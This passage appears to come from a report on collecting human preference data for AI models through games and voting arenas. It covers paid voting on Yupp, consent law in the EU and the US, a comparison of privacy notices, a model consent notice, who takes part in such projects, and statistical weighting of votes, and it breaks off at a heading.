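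*This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, an article in Tom's Guide, describes a chatbot whose users scratched a digital card after each vote. The card usually revealed between 0 and 250 credits. Since 1,000 credits were worth $1, a card usually paid at most 25 cents. A request cost 50 credits by default, according to the cryptocurrency newsletter Bankless, so a user made a profit only when a card paid more than that. Users could withdraw at most $10 a day and $50 a month, and first had to save up a minimum of 5,000 credits according to Tom's Guide, or 6,000 according to Bankless.

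The reporter made $6 in about 30 minutes, but estimated that users would usually earn between $1 and $5 an hour. Card winnings alone probably don't explain the $6. At the default price, a top card worth 250 credits left a profit of 200, so the reporter would have needed 30 requests in those 30 minutes, with a top card every time. Some of the money may have come from the free credits that Yupp gave new users.

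Nothing in the coverage suggests that a card paid more for choosing one model over another, but users could earn credits faster by skimming the two answers and moving on to the next card. SiliconANGLE reports that Yupp paid more for better feedback, but not how it judged quality. The Tom's Guide reporter noticed that selecting more feedback options earned more credits. Users who noticed this too had a reason to select options that hadn't affected their choice.

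The money may also have influenced what people asked. Tom's Guide advised readers to try coding, image generation and logic puzzles because these tended to earn more. Someone who asks for a logic puzzle to win a scratch card has little use for the answer, so their vote loses much of the advantage of a vote from someone with a real question. Yupp could have reduced this problem by letting users spend credits only on AI models, but people who didn't need more answers would then have had less reason to join.

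In the launch announcement, Gupta said that one user's feedback might be unreliable but data from millions of users would produce powerful signals. However, more votes can't correct a habit that many users share, such as choosing whichever answer they can read fastest to reach the next card.

Yupp announced its closure on 31 March 2026, less than a year after its launch. Nico reports in *Paid to use AI*, an issue of a start-up newsletter, that it had by then signed up more than 1.3 million people and offered over 800 models. The founders said the market had moved from chatbots towards agents, which use tools and carry out tasks. Comparing two written answers matters less when users expect finished work. Infinity Compliance quotes Gupta as writing that it was better to admit early that something wasn't working, and that Yupp would return its remaining money to investors.

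Nico adds two reasons, which are the newsletter's own. AI companies increasingly wanted judgements from specialists, including people with doctorates, instead of votes from the general public. Users also tired of comparing answers and wanted one model that worked. If the second reason is right, credits and scratch cards were not enough to keep users comparing answers once they lost interest.

None of these reasons shows whether Yupp's data was good. A company can collect careful votes and still find too few customers, or it can sell careless ones for years. Nico reports that several AI companies were paying for Yupp's data, which is evidence that they were interested in it but not that it was accurate. The number of sign-ups doesn't show whether the data was good either, because it includes people who joined for the free credits and never voted again.

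Another arena that pays could measure how cash affects votes by letting a random group of users earn credits but not cash. It should show both groups some of the same ready-made pairs, because users who write their own requests see different answers. If the users who can withdraw money vote faster, fail more test questions and choose shorter answers, the cash is probably making the votes worse.

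## Asking players for consent

A player who votes on pictures to earn coins may assume that the studio is choosing artwork for its next game. If the studio is selling the votes to an AI company, the player has not meaningfully agreed to that. Before their first vote, players need to know that their answers will train or rank AI models, because some players, such as illustrators who fear for their work, would refuse for that reason alone. They also need to know who will receive the votes, whether anyone will sell or publish them, and whether players can withdraw them.

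The easiest fact to leave out of a consent request is that votes can reveal personal information. Players' picture choices in Matchin were enough to guess their gender, and typed requests reveal more. Termignon and colleagues found that about 6% of compar:IA's prompts concerned politics and government and about 3% concerned health.

A short notice can be true and still omit most of how players' answers will be used. Zhou told players of Armchair Commander that the study would use their answers. From that alone, players would not know that Zhou was going to publish the votes and train an image model on the results.

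### Consent and legitimate interest in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people. This usually includes votes stored with an account, a device number or a typed request, but not a total such as 75 votes to 25. Anyone who processes personal data needs one of six legal bases, and those collecting preference data mostly choose between consent and legitimate interest.

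Valid consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In a game, this means players can refuse without a penalty, they agree to AI training separately from the general terms, they know who is asking and why, and they do something to agree, such as pressing a button. A box ticked in advance doesn't count. Withdrawing consent has to be as easy as giving it, so a studio that lets players agree with one tap can't make them send an email to withdraw.

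A company that relies on legitimate interest doesn't have to ask players for consent. It must have a lawful aim, need the data to achieve it, and judge that the interests and rights of the people concerned don't outweigh that aim. It must still inform people when it collects the data, and they can object. The company also has to consider what people would reasonably expect, so this basis is easier to defend for an arena, which people visit to compare AI models, than for a war game, which few people open expecting to train one. Public authorities can't use legitimate interest for their official tasks, so the French ministry behind compar:IA could not simply copy a private arena's approach.

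The EU may soon write AI training into this rule. On 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on the digital omnibus, a package of changes to EU data law. According to *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026), a new Article 88 bis would state that companies may develop and run AI on the basis of legitimate interest. People could object regardless of which legal basis a company used. For sensitive categories such as health, the exception would cover only data included by accident. The company would have to delete this data when it found it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs. A game that deliberately recorded players' political opinions could not use this exception.

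The Council had taken the opposite position in April, when Agence Europe (2026) reported that member states opposed the article. The EU's two data protection bodies had accepted the idea in February, provided that lawmakers added safeguards. In *AI* (2026), the privacy group noyb argues that the Council has added none, because the safeguards it mentions already apply. The group also expects companies' interests to prevail automatically. Cornelißen disagrees on that point, because the new article rests on an existing one that contains the balancing test. On Cornelißen's reading, the change would mainly settle a dispute about something many AI companies already do.

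Supporters of the change consider consent impractical. The law firm Noerr, in *Digital Omnibus AI is nearing the finish line*, calls relying on consent barely workable for AI training. This is persuasive for text gathered from millions of web pages, whose authors nobody can contact, but much less so for a game, where the player is already looking at the screen and can answer a question in half a minute.

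None of this is law yet. According to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February, and the two sides can negotiate only after that. A studio that launches a game in December 2026 has to follow the existing rules.

Cornelißen reports that, under another part of the Council's text, data with the names replaced by codes would not count as personal for a recipient who can't identify anyone from it. A buyer who receives votes without usable player IDs might then have no GDPR duties towards the players, although the company that holds the IDs still would. This makes the first notice more important, because the player may never hear from the buyer.

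### Deception and children's data in the US

The US has no general federal privacy law. Instead, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and its benefits don't outweigh that harm. A studio that tells players "Your picks help us improve the game" while selling those picks to an AI developer risks a charge of deception, even if the picks do improve the game.

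The same law limits how companies can change their terms later. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share customers' details, then rewrote its privacy policy and rented out details it had collected under the old one. In February 2024 FTC staff warned that companies that quietly change their terms to allow AI training could be breaking the law. Some states go further. California's privacy law, for instance, doesn't count agreement obtained through a manipulative design as consent.

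A separate federal rule, known as COPPA after the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, covers children under 13. It applies to companies whose services are aimed at children and to companies that know they are collecting a child's data. They need a parent's verified consent before they collect personal information, which can include a device number used to recognise a child over time. The rule also forbids them from requiring more information than an activity reasonably needs before a child can play a game or receive a prize. For example, a children's game can't offer a new costume in return for a date of birth it doesn't need.

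The FTC amended its children's privacy rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies must now let parents allow collection while refusing disclosure to third parties, unless that disclosure is integral to the service. The FTC said in its explanation of the amendments that disclosing children's data to train or develop AI is not integral. A drawing game that sends children's votes and device numbers to an AI company therefore needs two agreements from the parent, one for collecting the data and one for passing it on. A studio that trains its own model doesn't need the second agreement, but it must describe the use to parents and can't keep the data indefinitely.

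In the EU, children can consent to online services for themselves from age 16, but each country may lower that age to as young as 13, and France set it at 15. Most preference games can avoid these rules by admitting only adults, though stating this in the terms of service won't keep children out of a cartoon game. A neutral question about the player's age works better than "Are you over 18?", which makes the required answer obvious to a child.

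### When a university has to review the game

In the US, the federal Common Rule requires ethics review of federally conducted or funded research on people, and many universities apply similar standards to their other research. The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to general knowledge. This definition covers a professor who tests whether coins change players' votes and plans to publish the answer, but not a studio tuning its own picture generator.

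Many such games qualify for a lighter process. The Common Rule exempts brief, harmless interventions with adults who agree in advance, and gives playing an online game as an example. The researcher must also protect players' identities or collect only answers that couldn't harm them. The university usually decides whether a project is exempt, so the researcher still has to apply. A game that people play daily for months may not count as brief. This exemption never covers children.

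Partnerships between companies and universities can leave a gap in ethics review. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University published an experiment that had changed what 689,003 Facebook users saw in their news feeds. Cornell had decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook ran the experiment and Cornell's researchers worked only with the results. The journal later published a statement of concern that users might not have been able to opt out. An academic who joins a game project can avoid this gap by submitting the plan to their university's ethics board before players start voting.

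### Four notices compared

compar:IA asks visitors to tick a box before they can type anything. Termignon and colleagues call it a "data reuse consent checkbox", which suggests a direct question about reusing data. The instructions in Cnam's *Compar :IA pour discuter avec deux modèles d’IA et croiser leurs réponses* (2025), a handout from a French university for adult learners, describe it as a box for accepting the "modalités d'utilisation", or terms of use. On a download page for the data, compar:IA (2026) likewise states: "User consent is collected through the platform's terms of use."

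Ticking a box for terms of use is a weaker sign of agreement, because people routinely tick such boxes just to get access. The GDPR also requires a written request for consent to be distinguishable from other matters. Pupils may therefore depend on their teacher to understand what the box means. Cnam's handout lists comparing answers, trying new models and measuring their environmental footprint as uses of the tool, but does not mention publishing conversations. *Edu Flash* (2025), a newsletter for teachers from the school authority Académie de Strasbourg, does explain that companies and researchers will train new models on the data. The Académie de Paris warns against entering personal data.

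compar:IA removes about 5% of conversations before publication because its software detects personal information in them, and anyone who spots a case it missed can report it through a public form. But compar:IA's download page describes the software as anonymising such details, while Termignon and colleagues say that the team drops the whole conversation. A visitor deciding what to type would want to know which is true.

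Arena's privacy policy is much broader than the assurance in its FAQ. In the *FAQ*, Arena promises that anything it publishes or shares with a model developer is "de-identified to prevent it from being linked to you". But its *Privacy Policy* (2025) lets it give developers visitors' content "and other personal information" for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". It also lets Arena publish data that includes personal information. Arena may remove identities every time, but the policy doesn't require it to. Design Arena (2026), a smaller voting site, includes the promise in its policy: "We remove your personal identifiers before sharing your content with AI technology providers."

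Arena's policy also states that by using developers' models, visitors "direct us to disclose your personal information" to those developers. For visitors in Europe, Arena relies mainly on legitimate interest for its research, so it doesn't treat this sentence as their consent. Most people who type a question probably don't think they are instructing Arena to share their data.

Arena states that it doesn't "sell" personal information as US state privacy laws define the word. According to its FAQ, it earns money by offering evaluations based on human feedback to AI companies and other businesses. Both can be true, because a company can sell what it learns from votes without selling voters' personal information. Visitors who ask whether Arena makes money from their votes should still be told that it does.

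The December 2025 policy also adds research as a purpose, with votes and prompts as examples. The September version, LMArena's *Privacy Policy* (2025), doesn't include this in its list of uses. Both versions allow publication and sharing with developers, so the practical change may be small. Arena says it announces material changes by updating the date and posting the new text, or by "other appropriate means", so a regular visitor who never reopens the policy could miss them. Arena also warns that it may be unable to carry out some requests from people without an account, because it can't verify who they are.

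Zooniverse, the citizen science platform that grew out of Galaxy Zoo, has long asked contributors for very broad permission to use their work for research. Its user agreement explains that it does this because the team can't go back to every volunteer whenever the law or the project changes. Contributors keep ownership of what they submit. The agreement is more candid than most company terms, and volunteers who came to help astronomers probably share the platform's aims. The same wording would be hard to justify in a game that sells players' votes to any company that wants them.

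OpenAI can train on ChatGPT users' conversations without asking permission, unless they turn this off in the settings, according to ConductAtlas' summary of the policy, *Use of Content for AI Model Training*. The setting's name, "Improve the model for everyone", describes the benefit but doesn't mention the user's conversations. OpenAI's help pages have also warned that if people who turned training off rate an answer, the company may train on the whole conversation. Few people who press a thumbs-up are likely to expect this, and OpenAI could tell them in a sentence beside the button.

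### Notices inside a game

Most people skip notices even when they have nothing else to do. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for a fictitious social network. About three quarters skipped the privacy policy by choosing a quick-join option. Those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Nearly all (98%) missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to give up their first-born child as payment.

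Players are unlikely to read consent notices more carefully than other people do, because games train them to clear the screen quickly. A player who has dismissed a dozen pop-ups to reach the next level will probably dismiss the consent notice too. This habit can also cost players money. In 2022 Epic Games agreed to pay $245 million after the FTC accused it of arranging Fortnite's buttons so that players could buy items with a single accidental press. Putting a consent button where "Continue" usually appears takes advantage of the same habit.

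Small changes to the buttons also affect whether people consent. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues tested pop-ups that ask for permission to track web users. Moving the option to refuse off the first page raised the share who agreed by 22 to 23 percentage points. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain, but it is unlikely that all the extra people who agreed had changed their minds about tracking.

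Rewards can pressure players to accept even when the layout isn't deceptive. If the only way to keep a 60-day streak alive is to accept new terms, a player may agree to almost anything. A countdown such as "Accept in 10 seconds for double coins" leaves time to read about 40 words. Zhou's arrangement was better because labelling replaced an advert that players could already choose to watch for a reward. For consent to be free, players who refuse should be able to earn the same number of coins in about the same time. The notice should also appear between matches and without a timer, and refusing should not affect streaks or rank.

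Repeated requests are another form of pressure. Cornelißen reports that the Council's draft rules on tracking notices would let people refuse with one click and stop a site from asking again for the same purpose for at least four months. A game could adopt that limit for its own notice without waiting for the law.

A designer can find out whether a notice works by asking a random sample of players, right after they agree, what will happen to their votes. Suppose the question has four possible answers and 70% pick the right one. Some of them guessed. If k is the share who know and everyone else guesses at random, then

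k + (1 − k) / 4 = 0.70

so k is 0.60, and four in ten players agreed without knowing what they had agreed to. The designer should rewrite the notice before collecting more votes. Barring players who answer wrongly would punish them for the designer's bad writing, and would also change who is in the sample.

### Does a full notice spoil the data?

Players who know all this may behave differently. Some may refuse, and those who stay may vote as they think an AI company wants or try to steer the model. Knowing how their data will be used already affects what people type on compar:IA, where visitors leave out work matters because the site might publish them.

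Refusals can shift a result even when no player's preference changes. Suppose 750 of 1,000 players prefer A to B, for a Bradley-Terry gap of 1.10. After reading the consent notice, 300 players leave, of whom 60% prefer A. Of the 700 who remain, 570 prefer A and 130 prefer B, so the gap rises to 1.48.

This objection is a good reason to measure how disclosure affects votes, but it doesn't justify hiding the facts. A collector who leaves out the sale to keep those 300 players gets their votes because they don't know about it. The objection is also weaker for ready-made pictures than for typed requests, since choosing between two castles reveals little that most people would want to hide. A designer can test whether the notice affects votes by randomly giving players one of two honest versions, such as one that opens with the AI training and one that opens with the coins. If both groups vote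 alike on the same pairs, the order of the facts probably isn't affecting the votes. The test can't show how people who would decline after reading either notice would have voted.

Researchers can hold some details back until the end of a study. Under the Common Rule's exemption for brief interventions, adults can agree in advance not to know a study's exact purpose until the researcher explains it afterwards. A game could use this to hold back which pairs are test questions, or that the study is about button colour. It should still name the buyer at the start, because the GDPR requires a company to give the main facts when it collects the data. If a game holds something back, it should leave the votes unused for a week or so after the explanation, so that players who object can remove theirs before anyone trains on them.

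Asking for consent again later also helps, because a player may first agree to five quick votes and then go on to give hundreds. By then, the player knows what the task is like. Asking just the 16 most active players in Zhou's game a second time would have confirmed consent for nearly half of the data.

### A model notice

The notice below is for a mobile game for adults that gives players coins for comparing pictures. The studio sells their votes to two AI companies. The notice is about 130 words long and takes about half a minute to read. A link below it should lead to the full policy, including the studio's contact details and how long the studio keeps the data.

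| Line | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Help train AI with your picks?" | Many players will read only the first line, so it has to contain the main use. |
| "We sell your picks to Company X and Company Y, which use them to train and rank AI image models." | The word "partners" would hide both the sale and the buyers. |
| "Optional: let us publish your picks for researchers, without your name or player ID. Nobody can take them back after that." | Publication is a separate purpose and needs its own switch, which starts in the off position. |
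| "We also record your country and how long you take. Your picks may give clues to things like your gender." | Players can't guess what a few harmless choices reveal. |
| "A few pairs check that you're paying attention. The rest have no right answer." | Players learn about the tests and have less reason to guess what the studio wants to hear. |
| "You can delete your picks in Settings, but we can't remove their effect on models already trained." | An unlimited promise of deletion would be false. |
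| "If you say no, you can still earn the same coins by watching an advert." | Refusing costs nothing, so a yes means more. |
| "You must be 18 or over." | The game asks for the player's age on an earlier screen, and this line explains why. |
| "We'll ask again after 100 picks, and before any new use." | Regular players give the most data and should be able to reconsider. |
| Two buttons of equal size: "Use my picks" and "No thanks" | Neither button sits where "Continue" usually appears, so a habitual tap doesn't count as consent. |

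The separate switch for publication follows an idea in *Public AI Data Flywheel*, a draft set of questions and answers for users of a public AI service. Users can choose among several levels of sharing, from adding to overall usage figures to letting approved researchers study their chats. A later version lets them choose the licence for their contributions and change it for future ones. A picture game doesn't need that many options, and each extra one makes players more likely to tap through without reading.

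## Finding out who played and weighting their answers

People choose whether to join a game, which affects who is in the data, and how long to keep playing, which affects how much each person counts. A collector has to measure the two separately, because a game could attract a fair cross-section of the public and still get most of its votes from a few enthusiasts.

### Who joins

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project that collected conversations for training open chatbots. Over 13,500 people wrote messages and ranked one another's replies on a website with points, levels and leaderboards. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a survey that the team posted on the project's Discord chat server.

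Galaxy Zoo's team surveyed its volunteers in 2008 and 2009, mostly through a newsletter, as Raddick, Bracey and colleagues (2013) report in *Galaxy Zoo: Motivations of Citizen Scientists*. In *Quantifying online citizen science*, Strasser, Tancoigne and colleagues (2023) used usernames and public profiles instead of surveys. They looked for first names and birth years in usernames such as "bob1972", and read volunteers' profiles on the sites that had them.

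| Project and evidence | Sex and age | Education and country | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 270 survey replies | 89% male, median age 26 | Wide range of education | Kilcher and colleagues |
| Galaxy Zoo, 10,992 survey replies from adults | 82% male, mean age 43 | 118 countries, with over a third of replies from the US | Raddick and colleagues |
| Galaxy Zoo, usernames | 68% male, 35% of school age, 4% over 60 | 59% in the US and 25% in Europe, across Zooniverse projects | Strasser and colleagues |
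| Foldit, usernames and profiles | Median age 25, 65% under 30 | 80% of those who gave an occupation worked in science or IT | Strasser and colleagues |

The OpenAssistant survey reached only 2% of the volunteers, and Kilcher and colleagues expected active contributors to be more likely to reply. The 89% figure therefore describes active contributors better than it describes everyone who ranked an answer.

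The two estimates of the male share of Galaxy Zoo volunteers, 82% and 68%, show how much the method matters. The survey left out anyone under 18, and the share of men among its respondents rose with age, from 70% at 19 to over 90% at 80. The missing teenagers could therefore explain part of the gap, but they could explain all of it only if about 42% of school-age volunteers were male, which seems low given the 70% at age 19. The survey also had a response rate of about 6% and rewarded most respondents with early access to the next version of the site, which would have appealed most to enthusiasts.

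Ages taken from usernames are also biased, since teenagers may be more likely than pensioners to include a birth year. About 17% of the survey's American respondents were between 60 and 79, whereas the usernames suggest only 4% of all volunteers were over 60. A collector who needs to know how many older people played shouldn't rely on either figure alone.

The activity also affects who takes part. By the same username method, 92% of participants were male on SETI@home, where volunteers lent their computers to the search for alien radio signals, compared with 56% on iNaturalist, where people record plants and animals. Publicity matters too. OpenAssistant received many messages in Spanish because well-known figures in the Spanish-speaking machine learning community had promoted it.

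Education is a common source of imbalance. According to *Trade-offs in motivating volunteer effort*, most Zooniverse survey respondents had a bachelor's degree and over a quarter had a graduate degree. Over 60% lived in the US or the UK. On the Moral Machine, the game about self-driving cars, 492,921 visitors answered an optional survey about themselves. Most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

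### Arena's voters

Much less information is available about Arena's voters. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, with 77% of conversations in English. Later that year, *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) noted that no study had described the incentives or behaviour of an average user on such sites.

Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, have since analysed 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. The public log includes the language of each request and a code for each voter, derived from their network address, but not age, sex or education. The codes are imperfect, since a classroom may share one address and a person who votes at home and at work may have two. Chen and colleagues could still use them to follow many voters over time.

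Arena voters can choose a "both are bad" button. Chen and colleagues compared votes over time on the same pairs of models, using only models whose versions hadn't changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones. Controlling for the language, subject and difficulty of the requests barely changed the trend.

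Correcting for voters' age or sex would miss this change, because the same people were applying a higher standard. Comparisons between models were much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A collector can therefore combine comparisons from different months more safely than "both are bad" votes.

Chen and colleagues also corrected for the drift. For each of 18 models, they estimated the monthly rise from pairs that didn't include that model, then subtracted it from the model's own results. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Game developers can make the same correction by showing players a fixed set of old pairs every month. If players reject those pairs more often, their standards have probably risen.

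### A few players give most of the answers

Sauermann and Franzoni, in *Crowd science user contribution patterns and their implications*, measured how unevenly volunteers shared the work during the first 180 days of seven Zooniverse projects, which attracted 100,386 users. On average, the most active 10% of each project's volunteers supplied 79% of the work, ranging from 71% to 88%. The 73% of users who never returned for a second day supplied only 15%.

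Sauermann and Franzoni summarise this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if everyone contributes equally and approaches 1 if one person does nearly all the work. The seven projects averaged 0.85. The pattern has lasted. Strasser and colleagues found a coefficient of 0.84 for Galaxy Zoo in November 2019.

The heaviest contributors also took 14% less time per task on average. They weren't usually faster on their first day, so the difference probably came from practice. This speedup is useful when people are classifying galaxies. But in a preference game, a player who speeds up may have become better at judging or may have stopped reading, and you can't tell which from the time per vote.

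A few people sometimes contribute a noticeable share of a large dataset. In a project described in *A crowd of BashTheBug volunteers*, 9,372 volunteers examined photographs of tuberculosis bacteria growing in different drugs, and ten of them did about 13% of the work.

Arena's votes also came disproportionately from a few heavy voters. In Chen and colleagues' main sample, the most active 1% of voter codes accounted for 22% of the votes, averaging about 69 each, while the rest averaged 2.5. Removing the most active 1% lowered the share of "both are bad" votes from 17.1% to 16.7%, which implies that heavy voters rejected both answers 18% to 19% of the time, slightly more often than the rest. The monthly rise was almost the same without them, at 1.65 points. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether removing them would change the ranking of models.

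*3D Arena* (2025) describes a site where people compare AI-generated 3D objects, and argues that the site's votes come from a broad community instead of a few "super voters". The site had 123,243 votes from 8,096 users. The median user had cast 8 votes, and 3.7% of users had cast more than 50. That 3.7% could have cast anything from about 12% to 66% of the votes, so these figures don't show whether a small group dominated. A collector should publish the share of votes from the top 1% and top 10% of players to show how concentrated the votes are.

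### Weighting the votes

Weighting can correct an unbalanced group of players if the collector knows which group each vote came from. Suppose a game has collected 10,000 votes on whether A is better than B. Group X cast 80% of them and preferred A 70% of the time. Group Y cast the other 20% and preferred A only 40% of the time. A's raw share is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 40% = 64%

If the collector wants the two groups to count equally, each vote gets a weight equal to its group's target share divided by its actual share. A vote from X counts as 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 votes, and one from Y counts as 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 votes. A had 5,600 votes from X and 800 from Y, which now count as 3,500 and 2,000. That gives A 5,500 of the 10,000 weighted votes, or 55%. In the Bradley-Terry model, A's lead over B falls from 0.58 to 0.20.

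Weighting makes the result less precise because it depends more on the smaller group. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted votes that would give about the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

Here it is

10,000² / (8,000 × 0.625² + 2,000 × 2.5²) = 6,400

The 95% margin of error on the 55% is therefore about 1.2 percentage points, instead of 1.0 for 10,000 equally weighted votes. This increase is small compared with the nine-point error that weighting removes.

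The weighted result still hides a disagreement. X prefers A, while 60% of Y prefers B, so a model trained to produce outputs like A would disappoint most of Y. The collector should publish each group's results alongside the combined one. A developer who trains a reward model on the votes can multiply each vote's penalty by its weight, but training a separate model for each group may work better.

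Statistics can't determine the right target. A national health service might want its chatbot to suit all adults in the country, while a company that makes a drawing app may care only about its customers. A collector should choose the target before seeing the results, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever one produces the winner they prefer.

With several traits, the groups become too small. Two sexes, six age bands, four levels of education and ten countries make 480 combinations, so 10,000 votes would average only about 21 per combination. Survey researchers often use raking instead. They adjust the weights until the sexes match the target, then do the same for age, education and country, and repeat the cycle until all four match. Raking doesn't ensure that combinations match. For example, the weighted sample could have the right number of women and of people over 60, but too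 few women over 60.

### Limiting the heaviest players

The same formula can show what a collector gains and loses by limiting heavy players. Suppose 100 heavy players cast 80 votes each and 1,000 casual players cast two each, which is close to the imbalance on Zooniverse. The heavy players prefer A 70% of the time, and the casual players are evenly split.

| Method | A's share | Effective sample size |
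|---|---|---|
| Count every vote equally | 66% | 10,000 |
| Keep 10 votes from each devoted player and delete the rest | 57% | 3,000 |
| Keep every vote, but count each devoted player's 80 votes as 10 | 57% | 4,235 |
| Count every player equally | 52% | 2,414 |

The second and third methods give the same result, but the third is more precise because it uses all the votes. Deleting votes makes sense only when the collector suspects they are careless or fraudulent.

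If the aim is to find out what players as a whole prefer, each player should count equally. A compromise such as the third method may be better when the sample is small. If devoted players choose A as often as everyone else, limiting the weight of their answers makes the result less precise without correcting any bias.

The formula exaggerates how much precision is lost, because it treats 80 votes from one player as if they came from 80 different people. A player who loves bright colours will favour them again and again. If the correlation between any two of that player's votes is 0.05, the 80 votes carry as much information as

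80 / (1 + 79 × 0.05) = 16

independent votes. For a more reliable margin of error, the collector can draw a new sample of players at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result using all of their votes. Doing this 1,000 times shows how much the result depends on which people happened to play.

### When weighting fails

Weighting can correct only for traits that someone has recorded. *Chain of Alignment* (2024) recruited paid Americans to match the population on sex, age and political party. The participants were reasonably close on those traits, but only 6% were Hispanic, compared with 19% of US adults, and 31% were Protestant, compared with 46%. They were also more optimistic about AI than the public. If optimists prefer confident answers, the votes would overstate the appeal of confidence even though sex, age and party were about right.

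Weighting also works badly when a group has almost no players. If Y had cast only 100 of the 10,000 votes in the earlier example, each of those votes would need to count 99 times as much as a vote from X. The effective sample size would fall to about 400, and one unusual player could change the result. Limiting each weight to 5 would prevent this, but Y would then supply only 9% of the total weight instead of half. If nobody from Y played, there would be no answers to weight, and the collector would have to recruit people from Y or state that the results don't apply to them.

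The hardest problem is that people who choose to play may differ from others in their group. Suppose X is men and Y is women, and the votes come from a historical war game. The women who play it may like pictures of castles much more than other women do. Female players preferred A 40% of the time. If women in general prefer it only 20% of the time, and male players are typical of men, the true average is 45%. Weighting improves the estimate from 64% to 55%, which is still ten percentage points too high.

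Weighting can also make the estimate worse. If women in general prefer A 80% of the time, the true average is 75%, and weighting moves the estimate further from it. The collector can't tell from the votes alone whether weighting is helping or hurting, and needs votes from people who didn't choose to play. Even a small number would help. If 400 randomly recruited people judged the same pair, the margin of error would be about five points, enough to tell a true share of 75% from one of 45%.

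### Asking players about themselves

The French arena compar:IA doesn't ask visitors about their age, occupation or education. Termignon and colleagues say this protects privacy and makes the site easier to join, but also prevents them from weighting the votes. They believe visitors are more interested in AI than the general public. Nearly a third of requests concern science, technology or education, perhaps because schools use the site. Without information about visitors, the team can't separate pupils' votes from everyone else's. It may add a few optional questions.

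Each extra question about players makes them easier to identify. Sex, six age bands, four levels of education and 100 regions make 4,800 combinations, so a game with 10,000 players would average about two players per combination. Many players would be the only one in theirs, and anyone who knew those facts about them could find their votes. With four large regions instead of 100, the average rises to about 52. Publishing only the weights doesn't solve the problem, because a weight can reveal a player's group. In the example with two groups, every vote with a weight of 2.5 came from Y.

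Guessing traits from usernames avoids having to ask players about them, but players may not know it is happening. It also leaves out most people. On SETI@home, 21% of usernames contained a first name and only 0.4% contained a likely birth year. This is enough to estimate the make-up of a crowd of millions, but not to weight individual votes.

A collector can limit the intrusion by asking only a random fifth of players. In the example, this would give about 2,000 votes with known groups and an effective sample size of 1,280. The margin of error on the weighted result would be 2.7 points, small enough to detect that the raw result was nine points too high. If the groups vote alike, the collector can stop asking and delete the answers. However, people who decline to answer may have different preferences from those who agree.

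### Recruited panels

Researchers can instead recruit people according to who they are. The PRISM project surveyed 1,500 people born in 75 countries, 1,396 of whom then held 8,011 conversations with 21 AI models. It included samples designed to resemble the populations of the US and the UK. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) explains that participants first gave their age, sex, education, ethnicity, religion and country, and described how they wanted an AI model to behave. Researchers can therefore link each person's ratings to their background and stated values.

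In PRISM's survey, participants rated how important it was for an AI model to reflect their own values, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 54, and the answers varied widely (the standard deviation was 26), so people disagree about whether a model should adapt to their values. An arena that records only votes between two answers can't capture their opinions on this.

PRISM's participants were still more White, Western and educated than the world's population, and all of them spoke English. Panel members have also chosen to take part in research, so recruiting from a panel reduces self-selection but doesn't remove it.

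Community Alignment, a preference dataset with annotators in five countries, asks each annotator to choose the best of four answers that were deliberately generated to reflect different values. People can vote only for answers they see. If both answers to a question about caring for elderly parents stress independence, nobody can show a preference for family duty. An arena usually shows whatever two models write, so its votes may miss this kind of disagreement however many people take part.

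Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, converted each of these choices into three pairwise comparisons, pairing the chosen answer with each of the others. The three aren't independent, because they all come from one decision. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that preferred answers were only slightly more agreeable than the alternatives in Community Alignment, but the difference was larger in Arena's data. The balance of countries may not be the cause, since the two projects also used different questions, answers and instructions.

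Panels cost much more per vote than games. Sauermann and Franzoni valued volunteers' time at $12 an hour. At that rate, an hour from each of 1,500 people would cost $18,000 before recruitment fees. The 129,540 hours that volunteers gave to the seven Zooniverse projects would be worth about $1.55 million, so few collectors could afford to replace a popular game with a panel.

A small panel can show whether the game's votes need correcting. The collector could recruit 400 people from the target population and ask each to judge the same 50 pairs from the game. If the weighted game results match the panel's on most pairs, the collector has good reason to trust the game results on similar pairs the panel didn't see. If they differ consistently, for instance because players always like brighter pictures, the collector can estimate the difference and correct for it. If they differ unpredictably,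 the collector should present the votes as the preferences of the game's players only.

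## Collecting from an app built to keep its users

In games and arenas, people say which output they prefer. A company with a popular chat app can instead record what its users do. It can collect millions of likes, long conversations and return visits at no extra cost. Each is called an engagement signal when a developer treats it as a sign of preference.

Engagement signals contain less information than votes. A like concerns one answer and doesn't show what the user would have thought of another. A long chat may mean that the user enjoyed it, or that the chatbot needed several attempts to understand the question. The company also profits from the behaviour it measures, so it has less reason than a researcher to ask why engagement rose.

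### How the loop works

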